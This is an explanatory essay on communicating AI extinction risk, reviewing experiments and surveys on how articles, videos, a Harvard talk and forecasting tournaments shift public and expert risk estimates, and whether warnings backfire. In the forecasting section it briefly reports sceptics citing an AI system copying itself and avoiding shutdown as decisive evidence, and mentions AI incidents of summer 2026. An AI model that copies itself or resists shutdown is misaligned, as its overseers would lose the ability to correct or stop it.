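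This probably had little effect on the general public, since many people have never heard of the movement, although unprompted awareness of it rose in the months after the collapse. The association could matter more to academics, journalists and officials, who are more likely to know where research money comes from, but no published survey seems to have measured whether it does.

Labels may also put people off. A "doomer" expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" wants to develop AI as fast as possible. After Coxon resigned, The Information used a similar label in the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

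Labels like "doomer" and "accelerationist" suggest more certainty than people have. Someone can hold Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and still think humanity will probably survive, which most people wouldn't expect of a doomer. "Accelerationist" can describe someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or someone who accepts it but would rather their own country built superintelligence first.

Labels also encourage people to explain an opponent's motives instead of answering the argument. *Why They Disagree* describes a podcast guest who attributed talk of existential risk to the status anxiety of prominent men in science, who are used to being the cleverest people in the room. It also reports the opposite argument, that researchers censor themselves or deny the risk because it is unsettling. Either explanation could be true of some people, but that wouldn't help establish how dangerous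 AI is.

### Is the scepticism about status or about the argument?

Much of the scepticism among researchers is about the argument rather than the people making it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, later regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised speculation about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Another researcher, Thomas Dietterich, wanted careful risk analysis instead of questions about how much to worry. A more detailed account of the danger could answer both objections in a way that more famous signatories could not.

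The low status of AI risk as a topic does not seem to have held down researchers' estimates of the risk by much. The topic's standing rose sharply in May 2023, but when AI Impacts surveyed researchers that autumn, their estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome were no higher than in 2022. If status were the main cause of scepticism, researchers should have become more worried.

Status may have more influence on what researchers choose to read and work on, and those estimates would not reveal that influence. Someone who never looks into alignment risk because no respected colleague discusses it can honestly report that they are not worried. A survey could identify such people by asking sceptics whether they have read a full case for the risk and, if not, why.

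## Does outreach raise awareness, and does the effect last?

A single article or video about the dangers of AI makes people somewhat more worried for at least a few minutes. None of the experiments on AI risk described below followed up with participants weeks later, and research on other subjects suggests that most of the effect would have faded by then. People new to the arguments change their minds much more readily than people who already know them.

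### Experiments with a comparison group

Some experiments randomly assign people to read about AI risk, so a large difference between the groups afterwards almost certainly comes from the reading. The largest such experiments are three by Hoes and Gilardi, in which reading five headlines about extinction raised belief in existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which belief rose by 0.31 points. A shift of the same relative size would have been about 0.56 points, and the rise was not significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. The effect is probably real but small, which is unsurprising because participants read only five headlines.

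Reading a whole article can have a clear effect on some people. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford, that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the risks, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

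The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk most. In the control group, 2% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the four groups were equal in size, that difference is almost four standard errors. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the fearful one increased support for a six-month pause in development the most. Johanna tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to interpret the results with caution. The study also used only one article per tone, so something other than tone may explain why some articles had larger effects than others.

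An AI Impacts poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, was less encouraging. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

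One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", but the decoy shows why a comparison group matters, since some people evidently change their estimates for reasons that have little to do with what they read.

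In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. The argument from expert opinion did worst in the main round, although British parliamentarians had responded well to a list of eminent names. One reader suggested that the argument may have reassured participants, because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe and more than half of them had started above that.

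### Tests without a comparison group

The Existential Risk Observatory's media tests produced much larger effects, but they had no control group. *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports the first test, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video. Afterwards, on average, 40% either named AI as a possible cause of human extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction this century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

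In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 50 Americans each.

| Item | Named AI newly or ranked it higher | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, video | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
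| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trust explains the pattern, since more than 80% of participants trusted the outlets that did best, while about 58% trusted Fox News. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky demanded in his article that everyone shut down AI development. With 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 30% is only a little over two standard errors.

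A more basic problem is that people who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what could wipe out humanity. The test therefore shows little more than that they noticed the video's topic. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The same doubts apply to a pilot study by Noah Wilson, in which 52% of participants said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned.

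### How much is left a month later?

Research on persuasion in general gives a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI model for nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained. Less remained in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI moved people by 12.9 points at first and human persuaders by 7.3, but by the follow-up the AI effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human effect to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

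If the 6.8-point rise that Georgiadis measured faded as the AI's effects did in these studies, between one and three points would remain. Georgiadis was more optimistic, citing earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Unprompted awareness may also last longer than a change of opinion, because a person who no longer fears AI can still remember that some scientists do.

The lasting effect of a campaign depends on whether the effect that remains a month after each message keeps fading. Suppose people see one message a month, each message raises their estimate of the risk by 7 points, and 30% of any rise survives to the next month. If the remainder keeps fading at that rate, the total rise never exceeds 10 points, however long the campaign runs. If the surviving 30% is permanent, each message adds about 2 points for good, and a year of messages adds about 25. Researchers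 would need at least two follow-ups to distinguish these cases, because both predict the same result after one month.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence. After a 13-minute talk, he spent about 35 minutes discussing arguments and counterarguments with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took audience questions.

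*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies can develop AI largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. Those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so a few people moving from one range to the next can shift the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants chose the same range both times. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, an increase of two people. Strong agreement grew more, from 73% to 85%.

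| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing before, and judging from the totals, this person's estimate rose too. The drop in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it may be due to chance. The rest of the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. The groups had started with similar estimates.

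The audience was not typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book about AI killing everyone, and half of them already put the risk at roughly 50% or higher before Soares spoke. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median was 5%. The audience did not represent Harvard either, since only about 40% of its undergraduates agreed in 2024 that the risk should be a global priority. Newcomers who choose to hear the case may also be more open to it than those who don't.

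Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk did not convince them, the results overstate its effect. There was also no control group, so the effect of the arguments cannot be separated from the pressure to agree with a speaker the audience had just applauded. Organisers of a future event could accept more sign-ups than they have seats, allocate the seats by lottery, and survey the people who missed out at the same two times as those who attended. They could also ask someone else to run the survey, since both of its authors were on stage, and repeat it a month later.

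### Four months of paid argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, tested long debate between well-informed people. It ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

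*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. Some participants blamed the format, in which they debated a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates through written comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details by then. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

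The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller exchange between worried participants and sceptics in 2023 removed some of these obstacles. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that it lasted eight weeks and included video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Nearly all of this small convergence came from the worried side, and many participants did not attribute their change of mind to the other side's arguments.

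Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and both thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

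The sceptics said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would have shifted their views. The AI incidents of summer 2026 came closer to this than anything available in 2023, but the institute does not appear to have asked the same people again. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff helped find the worried participants.

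Some of the tournament's short-range predictions can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Sceptics who got this wrong have good reason to expect faster progress. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the more accurate forecasters did not tend towards any particular view of the long-term risks, so the scores do not show who is right about extinction.

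### Why an hour can do what four months cannot

A new argument should change someone's view more if they have heard few others. Suppose a woman who has thought about AI for two hours puts the risk at 10%, then hears an hour-long talk in which the speaker argues for 70%. If she gives every hour equal weight, she moves to 30%. A researcher who reached 10% after 500 hours and weighs the talk the same way moves to only 10.1%. Both responses can be reasonable. This also fits Field's experiment, in which short readings made no clear difference to AI experts.

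It doesn't fully explain the tournament, whose participants had months to hear new arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would know for decades whether they were wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. People usually keep their views in other disputes too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent reported a clear change of belief on either side.

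The tournament's participants also heard both sides at length, whereas most outreach gives newcomers mainly one. In AI Impacts' poll, a few lines of counterargument reversed the direction in which people's views shifted. A newcomer persuaded by outreach may therefore change their mind again after hearing a sceptical podcast. At Harvard, newcomers' views shifted even though Kestin raised objections on stage, but Soares was there to answer them.

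### Books, videos and protests

The most detailed estimates of outreach costs are for online video. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch multiply each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watch, which they assume is a third where they had no data. They then adjust the total for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches the funder's views. The best channels deliver an estimated 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video or buying a Super Bowl advert yields about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

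The adjustments affect the results a great deal. Videos by Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube, have cost roughly $1 million over ten years and been watched for an estimated 31.6 million minutes. Before adjustment, that is about 32 minutes per dollar, four times as much as advertising. Chen and Abramovitch judged his audience to be worth 12 times an average one, which alone raises the figure to about 380. Their judgment had some basis, since several people told them Miles was part of the reason they work in AI safety, but another assessor could easily have chosen 3.

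The underlying data were also unreliable. A creator whose channel they had rated at 18 adjusted minutes per dollar replied that they had overstated the costs and understated the viewing time, and that the correct figure was 389. The creator also pointed out that they had credited one podcast with 17 million views when it had closer to 1 million, and that some podcasts buy views through advertising. Chen also has a stake in the subject, because his organisation, Manifund, raises money for such videos. Mox gives a figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in an advert for its video creator fellowship, but this is not an independent check, because Chen had discussed running that programme there.

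Viewing time also doesn't measure how many people become aware of AI risk. At 120 minutes per dollar, showing one person a ten-minute video costs about 8 cents. If 40% of viewers newly thought of AI as an extinction risk, as in the Observatory's first test, and 15% to 42% of them still did a month later, each lasting change would cost between 50 cents and $1.40. The true cost is probably higher, because people who choose to watch videos about AI risk are more likely than paid participants to know about it already. Michaël's *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* also criticizes parts of the framework and proposes further criteria.

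Books and protests are harder to assess. The Harvard survey measured the effect of hearing an author speak, but no published study seems to have followed people who read the book. There also appears to be no credible published estimate of the cost per person reached by protests against AI development. A protest outside a company's office may reach a hundred passers-by directly and millions through the news, so any estimate would depend mostly on news coverage, which the organisers don't control. Researchers could get some idea of a protest's effect on awareness by asking the open question about extinction in a city before and after a large protest, and in a similar city without one.

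### Can warnings backfire?

Some people fear that warnings draw attention to AI's power and so speed up the race to build it. The best evidence comes from the industry. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but it is plausible that people who heard early on that AI could become extremely powerful wanted to build it themselves.

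That effect probably came from reaching a few founders and investors when hardly anyone took AGI seriously. Companies now advertise their AI's abilities without campaigners' help. An essay in Scientific American criticises hype in corporate research, such as a Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. Among the general public, warnings seem to increase support for restraint. Johanna's articles raised support for regulation, and Georgiadis found that participants became no more likely to favour military involvement in AI development, which suggests the warnings didn't make them want to win a race. But neither study included generals or ministers, whose reactions matter more for competition between countries.

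Warnings could also turn AI risk into a partisan issue. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the speed of AI development widened during 2026, which fits this idea, as do the weaker results for Fox News. But the Fox participants came from the same liberal-leaning survey site as the others, so their distrust of the channel is weak evidence of how its regular viewers would react. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may also have widened the party gap more than anything campaigners did. None of these experiments tests the idea well. A good test would give Democrats and Republicans the same warning and check whether their views moved further apart.

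Finally, frightened people may give up or avoid the subject, as Trippenbach and colleagues suspect. One reader of the Observatory's first study objected that giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out" should not count as a success. Someone replied on the Observatory's behalf that they had found learning about the risk stressful at times but had never regretted it, and that they believed people have a right to know. But this person went on to work on the problem, so they are not a typical case.

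The experiments show little sign of resignation in the short term. Johanna's participants who read either the fearful or the hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risk. At Harvard, support for making the risk a priority rose along with estimates of the danger. But stated intentions may not lead to action, and despair may take longer than an hour to set in. It may be safest to explain both the danger and what could reduce it. In Johanna's experiment, people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it.
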